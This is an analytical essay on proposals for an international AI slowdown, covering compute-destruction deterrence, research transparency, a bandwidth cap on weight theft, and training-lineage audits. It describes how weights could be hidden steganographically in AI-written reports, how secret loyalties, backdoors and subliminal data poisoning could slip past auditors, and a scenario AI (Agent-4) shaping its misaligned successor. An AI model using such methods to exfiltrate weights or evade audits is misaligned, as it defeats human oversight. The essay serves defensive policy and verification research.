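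China would also come out of the exchange weaker. Davidson's figures for 2040 give the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, but the United States has ten times as much as China in the protected reserves. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, since the side that cheated could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by then chip factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, which cost the company far less than this destruction would.

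One way to make the threat more credible, Davidson suggests, is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the datacenters of a country that breaks the deal, without human approval. But this would take the most important decision in the deal away from people, during a pause that exists because they aren't yet sure they can trust AIs.

Kokotajlo concedes that the threat might fail. He describes a case in which a new president favors AI and American companies say they have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries are not convinced, but they are not scared enough to wreck the world economy, so America goes ahead and they hope for the best. He still considers this better than the present course, because people would have had several extra years to study the problem, and because other governments would have acted if the risk had seemed high. The first reason is sound, but the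 second is weaker, since a government might think the risk was high and still decide that acting would do too much damage.

Davidson would rather ban new datacenters and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that deal collapsed, anyone who wanted to race would first have to build datacenters, which takes time. Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with this version, but he sees drawbacks. Algorithmic advances can't be undone, and the methods that keep existing AI safe could fail on new kinds of AI. The ban would also deny developers extra compute, which would let them use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in plain English.

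Neither is sure which version is safer. Davidson argues that governments should therefore start with the software version, because they could build more datacenters later but would find it very hard to persuade anyone to demolish trillions of dollars' worth that turned out to be dangerous. That seems right, provided governments can keep the new software out of hidden projects.

### The Consortium

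The countries in the deal form the Consortium, but each government, rather than the Consortium, regulates its own companies. The other governments can see what those companies are doing, partly because the plan's rule of total research transparency requires developers to publish nearly all frontier research. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials constantly calling each other, rather than two leaders signing a treaty and going home.

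The Consortium decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use, extends the monitoring to robots, and pauses development in the mid-2030s. It also decides that the AIs it releases to the public should be bad at AI research.

Most countries have little say in the agreement. Alexander describes every country except the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules, and in return they get datacenters on their territory, access to the AIs, and a share of the wealth. Alexander doesn't think their participation is strictly necessary and calls it a nice gesture. A host country like Mongolia could have more influence than its formal role gives it, because the datacenters would be within its reach.

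In the scenario's example of a decision, set in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. This would be very lucrative. But developers at this point show that a model is safe by studying it before they deploy it, and their evidence would mean much less if the model later acquired new abilities. Continual learning would also greatly help any hidden project.

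Because the research is public, companies and nonprofits around the world notice the result and start arguing about it. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. The disagreement reaches the American President, who calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban as long as America adopts one too, and the regulators work out the details.

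Outside experts influence this decision by raising the alarm, but the US President and Xi make it in a phone call, without any legislature or court taking part. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret how little serious domestic regulation the scenario includes before the deal. In the scenario, Congress passes an AI transparency act in 2027 and some other modest reforms, but nothing that changes the basic situation. Kokotajlo has since suggested that a US law should empower the government to stop an intelligence explosion and also make the President answer to the Supreme Court or a congressional committee, which would change the President's position in the call with Xi.

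### A deal without a decision procedure

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a blog post, argues that Plan A is only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how each country would monitor the other's chips and how each could destroy them, but it contains almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that. The scenario bans practices that most nations consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout", which the critic takes to mean that powerful countries get their way.

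The critic argues that agreements normally exist to prevent this. Under the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure, for example, a small country can sometimes win a case it would lose in a contest of strength. The critic asks whether Plan A is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It asks two rivals to give each other power over much of their economies, and if they fall out, they can only protest or use that power.

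The critic also suspects that the gap would be hard to fill. If the United States and China are the only members with real votes, someone has to break ties, and neither would want to give that power to a third country. There's no particular reason to expect a contest of strength to produce wise decisions. In AI 2040, the Consortium usually does what the AI Futures Project would want, and the critic can't tell whether the project expects this or only hopes for it.

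A co-author of the plan replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. Until then, the co-author wrote, transparency and mutual destruction would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. Discussing the dispute over continual learning, Kokotajlo similarly argues that most disagreements would not be serious enough for anyone to destroy compute, so governments would use tariffs and other ordinary diplomatic tools. He adds that the more frightening a project was, the less likely it would be to go ahead.

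The critic answered that the lack of structure would also keep countries from signing. A leader in Beijing or Washington would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from a rival who could press the button. The rival might press it for reasons unrelated to AI. China could decide that its economy depends less on chips than America's and that it would gain if both sides lost them, or an unstable American president could do something rash. The warning signs might also be less clear than in a nuclear standoff, where radar can show that missiles are in the air. The sign of an intelligence explosion might be a panel of experts, who often disagree, concluding that one has probably begun.

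The critic is more convincing on whether countries would sign. An imperfect deal could be better than none, but that doesn't help if its flaws prevent the deal. Still, no written procedure could force a nuclear power to accept a ruling it considered fatal, so any version would probably involve some yelling. A procedure could settle smaller questions in advance, such as who examines a disputed experiment and whether it has to stop in the meantime. MIRI's draft treaty at least sets up a standing body for its own, stricter rules.

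Kokotajlo's greatest fear about the plan is related: that regulators will approve something dangerous. He thinks building superintelligence at all carries this danger, but that Plan A gives regulators more time, information and outside criticism than they would otherwise have. He recommends a complete shutdown to anyone who finds this too risky.

### What the inspectors could read

The same critic is alarmed by the monitoring. Plan A gives governments physical access to almost all AI computing, including the text that goes in and out, to confirm that nobody is secretly training a model. In the scenario, people use AI to run companies, design products and plan political campaigns by the 2030s. The critic compares the plan to letting the government see every file on your computer.

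The plan sets aside some compute for inference with zero data retention, meaning the company keeps no record of what users ask or what the AI answers. Worldwide, consumers get at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute with full zero retention. Another 100 million may run with probabilistic zero retention, a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion without any zero-retention guarantee. If the world used all of these allowances, about one millionth of the compute would have full zero retention.

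Users couldn't easily go elsewhere, because the plan also bans new advanced open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The scenario has an elaborate system to stop countries from leaving the deal, but the critic finds nothing comparable to stop them from quietly dropping the privacy rules.

Others share this worry. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the plan has anti-authoritarian intentions but that its restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, is less hostile. Mutual compute destruction would let any of two to five powers shut down AI for everybody, including themselves. Buterin considers that much less dangerous than a pause button that lets its owners cut off people they dislike and exempt themselves. This is a good argument for the destruction scheme, but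 it doesn't address the monitoring, which a government could aim at particular people.

The author who had replied on decision procedures conceded more here, writing that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with a much larger share of inference under zero retention. If so, governments can enforce the slowdown without being able to read nearly everything, and the tight caps are hard to justify. But according to a reply on behalf of the scenario's writers, without the ban, freely available models would probably lead to terrorists engineering pandemics eventually, though the defenses that the scenario's governments build in the early 2030s might be enough to prevent the worst.

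The author also admitted that the United States and China could start with Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version with no privacy, but argued that the same could happen under every other proposed plan, and that surveillance would be worse in a race. Another commenter added that governments can in principle already read conversations with models that run on large companies' servers. A third said that the US government can now legally demand recorded conversations when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, whereas under Plan A it would have access to the hardware from the start.

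A more basic criticism in the same discussion is that for every plan to spread power, there is an otherwise identical plan in which the people who carry it out keep the power for themselves. The governments negotiating Plan A could choose that plan instead, and the commenter asks why China would agree to privacy rules when it could have a deal without them. The reply was that concentration of power is a matter of degree. Several governments sharing control would be far better than one dictator, it argued, especially if some remain democracies because the public can see how companies train their AIs and can catch a leader who tries to use them to seize power.

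## AI 2040's proposal to open frontier research to the public

*AI 2040* proposes total research transparency, under which developers would publish the algorithms, code and documentation behind nearly all their frontier research but keep their model weights secret. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, Kokotajlo says conversations with customers should obviously stay private.

The rule would reverse current practice at frontier companies, which guard their algorithms as their main advantage over one another. The AI Futures Project supports it for two main reasons. Its biggest worry about Plan A is that governments and companies will make bad decisions, and it thinks outsiders are more likely to catch the mistakes if they can see the evidence. It also expects openness to make it harder for the people who run AI to abuse their power.

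### Four ways to handle research secrets

The AI Futures Project compared total research transparency with three alternatives.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and their computers are inside a guarded perimeter, along with American and Chinese auditors. The auditors write reports, and both governments approve what is released, possibly with passages removed. Model weights also leave the perimeter for the datacenters that serve customers, and researchers take what they remember with them when they go home.

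Algorithmic security tries to stop that last leak by confining researchers and auditors to the site and cutting off their communications. The auditors' reports are also a risk, because someone could hide pieces of the weights in them. People outside can't really supervise anything with so little information coming out, which the AI Futures Project describes as "handing off trust" to the auditors.

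A shutdown bans AI research that needs a lot of compute. Companies declare their chips and inspectors visit, and they can confirm that a company has stopped without reading its algorithms. AI 2040 includes a shutdown of about six months in 2029, and MIRI wants a similar one that lasts much longer.

| Regime | Who can read the research | Whom outsiders have to trust | Algorithmic progress that leaks |
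|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everyone | The monitors who check that the logs are complete | About 67 percent |
| Filtered transparency | People on site; everyone else gets approved reports | The auditors and the officials who redact their reports | About 47 percent |
| Algorithmic security | Only people confined to the site | The auditors on site, almost completely | About 14 percent |
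| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | The inspectors who look for hidden chips | Not applicable |

The percentages are the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much algorithmic progress would reach hidden projects. It calls them very rough and invites security experts to make better ones. It estimates that only about two thirds would leak even with total research transparency, because some progress consists of hard-to-transfer huge datasets or software that works well only on particular hardware.

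Under filtered transparency, a surprisingly high 47 percent of research progress would still reach a hidden project, by the proposal's estimate. A good algorithm is often simple enough to memorize, so guards at the door do little to stop leaks. If the estimates are roughly right, total transparency would give a hidden project about 1.4 times as much as filtered transparency, and governments that wanted to keep much more than half of the progress secret would have to lock researchers in. The choice then depends on whether hidden projects or bad regulation is the greater danger, and the AI Futures Project thinks bad regulation is.

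### Inside the datacenters

Total research transparency separates inference datacenters from research datacenters. Inference datacenters run approved models for customers. They accept any request but send out only what monitors have verified as output from those models. Research datacenters, which are for training and experiments, are more dangerous because someone could use one to start an intelligence explosion. AIs that do AI research also have to run there, under strict controls.

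Technology companies would still own the research datacenters. Several companies would share a campus, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that each company logged its activities in two internal databases. The first would be opaque, meaning that no human, including the company's own researchers, could look at it directly. It would hold model weights, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it runs, and some of the training data and settings. The second would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AIs write out. People could read it directly only from inside the campus's security boundary.

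A third database is open to everyone. It records everything that goes in or out of the campus, including what the companies' researchers do with the machines. Anyone can also request information from any part of the internal database except the opaque part. For example, a journalist could have an AI search a campus's internal records and write a short report on the state of continual learning.

People can also buy compute on the campus and use it much as the companies' own researchers do. They can follow a training run as it happens or experiment on a partly trained model. In 2026, only a small fraction of the people who could do alignment research have access to the latest models, so this could let many more of them do it.

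Because the campus sends out only about one megabyte of data per second, it auctions the bandwidth. A copy of everything that leaves goes into a free database, so a rich bidder can't buy exclusive knowledge. But bidders still choose what to investigate, and a large company could afford many more questions than a university. Everyone also has a reason to let somebody else pay for a report and then read it for free. Governments would probably have to fund the questions that nobody has a commercial reason to ask.

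The separation between research and customers also has an exception. Guards would carry records of high-risk uses, such as work relevant to engineered pandemics, from the inference datacenters to the research datacenters, where safety researchers could study them. The guards would also carry some ordinary users' records, which is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's view that conversations with an AI should be private.

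### What one megabyte per second lets out

The cap on outgoing data is mainly meant to stop anyone from copying the weights. Alexander estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that copying them would take decades, but this estimate holds only under certain conditions.

A channel that carries one megabyte per second can move about 31.5 terabytes out in a year. Large models today have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief using the whole channel could copy it in 23 days, or in about six by first compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality.

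The theft would take two decades only if the file were about 630 terabytes, or around 315 trillion weights at two bytes each. Models could get much larger by the mid-2030s, but stealing one with 100 trillion weights would still take only a little over six years, and the planned pause might not have ended by then. If each research datacenter had its own allowance of one megabyte per second, ten datacenters with the same model could leak it ten times as fast.

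The bandwidth cap protects the weights much better if a thief can use only a small part of the channel. That is likely, because other people are bidding for the bandwidth and anyone can inspect what leaves, so the thief would have to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking reports or code. If hidden data made up 1 percent of the traffic, stealing the two-terabyte model would take more than six years instead of 23 days.

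However, the free database would then help the thief, because anyone who could decode the hidden data could download it without bidding for bandwidth. The AIs that write the reports would be well placed to hide it there. So the safety of the weights depends on how much hidden data the traffic can carry. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the plan sets a precise target for verifying compute but gives no comparable figure for hidden data. The commenter thinks researchers could work out an upper limit, and that nobody is trying to.

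The weights could also leak in other ways. Companies have to send them over a fast connection to the inference datacenters, which serve the whole world and so can't work under such a tight cap. Security there depends entirely on checks that let only genuine model output through, and even genuine output could help someone train an imitation of the model. People could also carry the weights out on a drive, which is why Alexander has guards search everyone who enters or leaves. The AI Futures Project describes the cap as one layer of defense, and for models near today's size it couldn't be the main one.

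### Officials, chosen experts and everyone else

Someone has to decide which algorithms are too dangerous and when a model is safe enough to train further. If companies keep their research secret, a few officials make these decisions, and the only experts with the latest information work for the companies those officials regulate. The AI Futures Project doesn't think anyone can rely on these experts for unbiased advice.

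Governments could instead show the evidence to selected academics and rival companies. A rival has a good reason to report something reckless. But the government might choose the wrong experts, and all companies have an interest in playing down problems that would lead to rules for the whole industry. If the evidence is public, anyone can write a risk analysis, and officials can read many before they decide. A judge or a member of Congress can also check whether a regulator is punishing a company for political reasons or the company is complaining about a fair decision.

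A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives some first-hand support for this in an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. The researcher had just spent months on a report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models. For each question METR wanted to ask the companies, it had to explain in advance how the question related to misalignment. This let it ask about dangers it already had in mind, but not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend of the researcher compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" without having the blueprints.

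For months, only a small group at METR could see all the answers. Once the companies had finished their redactions, more people could discuss the material, and these people raised many points the group had missed. This is one evaluator's experience with companies that were cooperating voluntarily, and a regulator with legal powers could insist on better answers. But it suggests that a small group of experts will miss things even if it is competent and independent.

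Publicity should also make it harder to hide an illegal training run, because a company can learn what a few overworked auditors usually check but can't predict what thousands of strangers will look for in its logs. The AI Futures Project thinks the same scrutiny would nearly eliminate the danger of secret loyalties, unless the American and Chinese governments conspired to hide one. That seems too strong, because some of the training data, an obvious place to plant a loyalty, stays in the opaque database. The public would still depend on whatever checks the monitors run on that data.

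### More complaints than anyone can judge

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagines how public oversight might work on an ordinary day. India's leading company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics feel that the model has also become smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. They email America's AI safety institute to say that the paper leaves out too much for anyone to reproduce the work.

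In this scenario, the institute has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because they were concerned about a computing cluster in the ocean that is harming fish. The institute is also getting emails about that cluster, bias in a European model, and the persuasive powers of a Brazilian one. By the time it makes progress with the Indian regulators, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. Signs then appear that the technique makes models more inclined to scheme, but the President is occupied with a diplomatic dispute and a speech about the harm to fish.

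The commenter doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half this way, and would rather they controlled chips. Part of the story depends on the rule failing, since under total research transparency the academics could look up the missing details themselves. The rest could happen even if every company published everything. Outsiders can produce complaints much faster than an agency can hire people to assess them. AI assistants might help sort the complaints, but the commenter doubts that they would fix the dysfunction.

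Officials can also ignore good advice. AI 2040's list of ways the plan could fail includes cases in which the monitoring works but regulators defer too much to the companies. Making research public also doesn't change who makes the final decision. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the idea that everyone should know how companies train AI, but describes the agreement as a channel for "the well-informed brute exercise of force" because the two leaders still settle disputes by bargaining.

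Even so, publicity limits what those leaders can get away with. In AI 2027, only the Oversight Committee's members and their staff could read the logs, so a united committee had little to fear from them. In AI 2040, a court, an opposition party or a foreign newspaper could find out what was in the logs and object, though none of them could order a halt unless the law gave them that power.

### The price of publishing

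The AI Futures Project concedes that its proposal would help hidden projects. Its main remedy is to discourage companies from inventing dangerous algorithms. It also expects hidden projects to be short of compute. In the scenario's example, a hidden Chinese project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, roughly 1/200 of the open projects' research compute. But *Additional research for Plan A*, one of the plan's supplements, says that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and are still very uncertain.

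Controlling compute also offers little protection if somebody discovers an algorithm that needs very little of it. One commenter thinks such a discovery is likely, and wants security clearances and criminal penalties to keep advanced AI research from spreading. Another worries that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. If total research transparency turned out to be a mistake, governments could stop further publication but couldn't take back what was already public.

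A different commenter pointed out that secrecy has its own problem. If American and Chinese officials monitored each other's laboratories and told nobody else what they saw, both governments would have any extremely efficient algorithm that appeared, and each could run it without the other's knowledge. Governments are also better placed than most people to build a hidden datacenter. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from small groups but leave it with the two parties most able to break the deal.

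The AI Futures Project expects publication to slow research down, though others in this debate expect it to speed research up. Its reasoning is that companies would have little reason to spend money on a discovery that their competitors would get immediately. Its example is "neuralese", a way for AIs to reason in numbers that humans can't read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid neuralese, but each company has a reason to work on it in case a rival develops it first. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was working on it, and would gain little by doing so itself. If only auditors could see the research, a company might still develop neuralese in secret and then try to persuade the government that it was safe.

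The commenter who wants secrecy argues the opposite, saying that most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their ideas, as Google did when it published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Publication could plausibly have both effects, since companies might discover less while everyone learns of each discovery sooner. Other commenters add that being first would still be valuable, and that companies might switch to research that is useful only with their own data or hardware. The plan's exemptions would encourage this switch by letting some datasets and training settings stay secret. AI 2040 accepts that companies may invest less in algorithms, but it would be a problem if that investment moved to research the public can't see.

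The AI Futures Project also worries about "safety theater". A company that has to publish everything may avoid looking for bad behavior in its models, because it couldn't hide what it found. Under filtered transparency, it would have to tell only the auditors and some other companies. The right to buy compute partly offsets the problem, since outsiders could run the tests the company avoided.

Political opposition may be the hardest obstacle. The AI Futures Project expects the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the rule, because companies would lose their best-kept secrets and the government would be handing them to China. China might oppose it too. Total research transparency depends most on radical transparency, independent audits and honest disclosure of work with military links, and Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political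 Feasibility* that the Chinese state is good at building infrastructure and directing companies but much less suited to these tasks.

Smaller disclosures would still be useful. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that well-designed transparency measures could improve that evidence. Companies could report selected indicators of progress without publishing their algorithms.

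The METR researcher, writing in Planned Obsolescence, would prefer total research transparency but doesn't expect it, because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. The researcher instead predicts a more limited system that relies on third-party auditing, and describes METR's job as building the prototype. The researcher thinks auditors can do a lot, but that anything short of full openness will make it harder to know whether the most powerful AIs deserve trust. The public would mostly see the auditors' conclusions and little of the evidence, so it would matter much more who chose the auditors and what questions they could ask.

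## Records of how each model was trained

Auditors need a way to check what a developer tells them about a model. One option is a model lineage record, a full list of the earlier models, data, code, training steps, and AI systems used to make the model.

Companies already keep parts of such a record for ordinary business reasons. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends an "AI Bill of Materials" for every model a business uses, covering its architecture, data sources, software components, later changes, and history of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data). A review of engineering practice, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), describes a shift from editable logs toward records that reveal tampering. These businesses mainly want to know that the model they run is the one they approved. In a slowdown, overseers would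 also want to know which AIs took part in the research, which the AI Bill of Materials doesn't cover.

Several plans for a slowdown rely on this kind of record without calling it lineage. AI 2040 has companies log their research in databases that outsiders can query. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and enforcing that rule would require knowing when each model finished training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, which addresses sabotage rather than a slowdown, proposes that companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data so that an attacker can't add data unnoticed.

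### What an overseer could learn

The simplest use of these records is to look for a forbidden training run. Each entry would give the number of chips in a run and how long they ran, so an auditor could add up the entries and compare the total with the amount of computing the company's chips could have done. To enforce a rule about older models, the auditor would compare the date a model finished training with a log of the jobs it was used for afterward.

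In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee could have used a lineage record to find out which training data and code Agent-4 wrote for its successor, and which answers it graded. The committee could then have told the company to rebuild the successor without Agent-4's contributions, even if it couldn't prove that Agent-4 was misaligned. But Agent-4 was doing so much of the research that little would have been left.

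Secret loyalties are harder to find. Whoever plants one through training has to add data or change a training step. An accurate record will include the change, but among an enormous amount of other data. If the record is false, the steps it lists won't produce the model's actual weights, and an auditor who repeats them can discover the mismatch.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes how the developers of a small Tamil language model traced the data behind one version. Their rule let frontier models plan the work, write code, and write the user's side of the practice conversations, but not the assistant's replies, which teach the model how to answer. They found two places where text from frontier models had got into the data anyway. They had also used a public dataset labeled with a license that allows commercial use, although the license of the original English data forbids it. A record can therefore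 be wrong without anyone being dishonest, for example when a developer copies a supplier's mistaken label.

### Repeating parts of the training

Reading a lineage record isn't enough to check it, because a dishonest developer could write a convincing one for a run that never happened. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, put together a set of tests, building on earlier methods for proving who had trained a model. The most important test is to repeat some of the training. Together with the sealing step that other designs use, it works like this:

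1. During training, the developer saves the data in the order the model saw it, the code and settings, and a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) at regular intervals. The checkpoints divide the run into segments.
2. The developer computes a hash of each item and gives the hashes to the auditor. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different one. The developer has now committed itself to one version of events without revealing it.
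3. The auditor picks segments at random. This has to come after the hashes, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could make sure that those segments were genuine.
4. For each chosen segment, the auditor gets the starting checkpoint and the data, confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, the developer has falsified 10 of them, and the auditor re-runs 200. The chance of missing one particular false segment is 800 in 1,000. The chance of then missing another is 799 in 999, and so on down to 791 in 991 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.106, so the auditor has about an 89 percent chance of catching at least one. In general, if k of N segments are false and the auditor re-runs s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

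1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a run of 1,000 segments, this gives:

| False segments | 50 re-run | 200 re-run | 500 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 93% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks are good at catching large frauds but bad at catching small ones. Hiding a month of extra training inside a declared run would probably require falsifying many segments. Planting a secret loyalty might require falsifying only one, and re-running 200 segments would then catch it one time in five. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions of data, including those that insert a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular input sets off). A one-in-five risk of being caught might still deter a company that stood to lose its business, but it seems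 less likely to deter a person who expected to end up in control of the world's most powerful AI.

Re-running 200 of 1,000 segments also takes a fifth of the original compute. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for a less compute-intensive way to decide which segments to re-run. They noticed that a model's memorization of text is unusually strong just after training on it, then fades. An auditor can test whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that supposedly came just before it. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, this test exposed a fake history that joined two different runs, and another in which the researchers had made up the checkpoints in between. Testing 1 percent of the data this way adds about 1.3 percent to the original compute. But the test can't reveal undeclared data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test for.

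A developer could train a model first and then invent an innocent dataset that could have led to it. One proposed safeguard is to calculate the order of the training data from the dataset itself, so that changing a single bit scrambles the order. This works only if the developer has all the data before training starts. It doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, because the model generates the data during training. Frontier developers now do much of their training this way, so this is a serious gap.

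### Getting exactly the same answer

In 2023, an auditor who repeated a segment of training usually got slightly different weights from the developer's, even if both were honest. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If you round to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if you add the two 4s first, you get 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. Auditors therefore had to accept a near match, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within the margin they allowed.

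Researchers have since found ways to remove the margin. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the developer logs which way it rounded wherever this matters, and the auditor copies those choices. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the order of every operation. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights, and anyone can repeat any step of its main training run on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result. Repeating the whole run on one machine would take far too long, so the plan is for many people to check a few steps each. If they covered every step, there would be no risk of a backdoor being missed because the auditor sampled the wrong steps.

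However, training ran about five times slower than with standard software. Governments might mind this less during a slowdown, but the company would still pay for five times as many chip-hours.

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) got exact matches with less overhead by having the auditor use the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Making the training repeatable and recording it added 13 to 50 percent to the training time for a model with 7 billion weights. They then planted three lies in a 100-step fine-tuning run: a false report of the model's error, a false report of how much its weights had changed, and a skipped update. Their auditing program drew ten steps at random and accepted the first seven. It rejected the eighth and stopped, because the developer had reported no change in the weights but the re-run gave a change of about 0.085. Separate checks aimed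 at the other two lies caught both. The audit still took about 145 seconds, roughly 40 percent of the 363 seconds the training took.

Xia and colleagues also tried to save work by concentrating on steps where the developer's own figures looked unusual. They calculated how many steps an auditor would have to check for a 90 percent chance of including a false one, and timed the audits. When the cheating involved changing the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the targeted audits took 49 or 67 percent less time than purely random ones. They took 38 percent longer when the cheating involved skipping updates, which often left the figures looking normal, and an auditor usually won't know which kind of cheating to expect.

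All these models are tiny by frontier standards. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues judged that audits strong enough to rule out serious deception by a frontier company were not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

### Missing entries

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) explains that sealed logs and exact re-runs can show that nobody altered a record afterward, but not that whoever kept the log was honest.

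The obvious way for a company to cheat is to train a forbidden model and leave it out of otherwise accurate records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, therefore treats undeclared computing as a separate problem. Inspectors would have to account for what all the known datacenters were doing and then search for hidden ones. Power meters and devices that intercept the traffic between chips could help, but the technology needs a lot more work. One unsolved problem is how to estimate the time a datacenter should need for a given job. If a company can finish a run in three weeks but reports that it took four, it has a week of computing left for something else.

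Small omissions could be even harder to spot. A researcher might ask a forbidden model for an idea and then type it into an experiment as their own. A log of the model's conversations would include the question, but nothing would connect it to the experiment.

Auditors can fill some gaps in the records by examining the models themselves. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that compares samples of two models' weights to test whether one descends from the other, without relying on the developer's label. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) covers cases where nobody has reliable records of which model came from which, but its method requires the auditor to know what tasks the developers fine-tuned their models for. Both methods are meant for models that developers made by modifying other models, so they would probably be much less useful if a developer trained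 a new model from scratch on text that another model had written.

### Harmless-looking data

A model can pick up traits from another model's writing that a reader would not see in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, had a model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase ordinary text. Training another model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, and the preference rose even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. They conclude that nobody could detect this by inspecting the content.

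It isn't clear how far this applies to frontier training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern when developers train all of a model's weights. The question is harder to settle because some of the original experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't give details of how the service works.

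With a lineage record, overseers could ban all data from a distrusted model without having to find anything wrong with the data itself. But the developer could lie about where the data came from. Repeating the training would confirm which data the model learned from, but not the source of that data. To check the source, the auditor would also have to re-run the model that supposedly generated the data.

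In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. An auditor could therefore confirm every entry in a record, find nothing objectionable in the data, and approve a misaligned model. Xia and colleagues say their audit doesn't cover harmful data that the developer logged honestly. Donaghy and colleagues likewise promise certainty only about what data went into a model, not about whether that data was harmless. The data is still worth keeping because, as Forethought suggests, auditors could use it when they test the finished model.

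### Who keeps the record and who reads it

A developer can keep its data, code and checkpoints and give only their hashes to someone else on the day it makes them. This reveals almost nothing, but the developer can't later rewrite the record unnoticed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes re-running parts of the training on a small, isolated group of chips that both the developer and the auditor trust, so the auditor never sees the raw data.

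If the developer alone could read the record, its trade secrets would be safe and its safety staff could still trace problems. But a company's executives are among the people best placed to plant a secret loyalty in its models, and they would control the record.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a central registry of frontier models. A regulator could then demand missing entries and compare companies. But a registry with full lineage records would amount to instructions for building every frontier model in the country, and both thieves and ambitious politicians would want it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralize information and power. They suggest that if a monitoring system can also enforce the rules, several parties should have to approve any use of its enforcement power.

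Rival states have the strongest motive to find a false entry. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) propose letting American and Chinese inspectors into AI companies in each other's countries, where they could question employees and read job logs, code, compute records and internal messages. The companies already save most of this, so the plan needs no new technology. Choussat and Khoja aren't very worried about trade secrets because they think spies and departing employees already leak so many. Ideas may leak that easily, but repeating a segment of training also requires the checkpoint and the data. Few governments would let a rival's inspectors take those home, so the re-runs would need something like the isolated chips.

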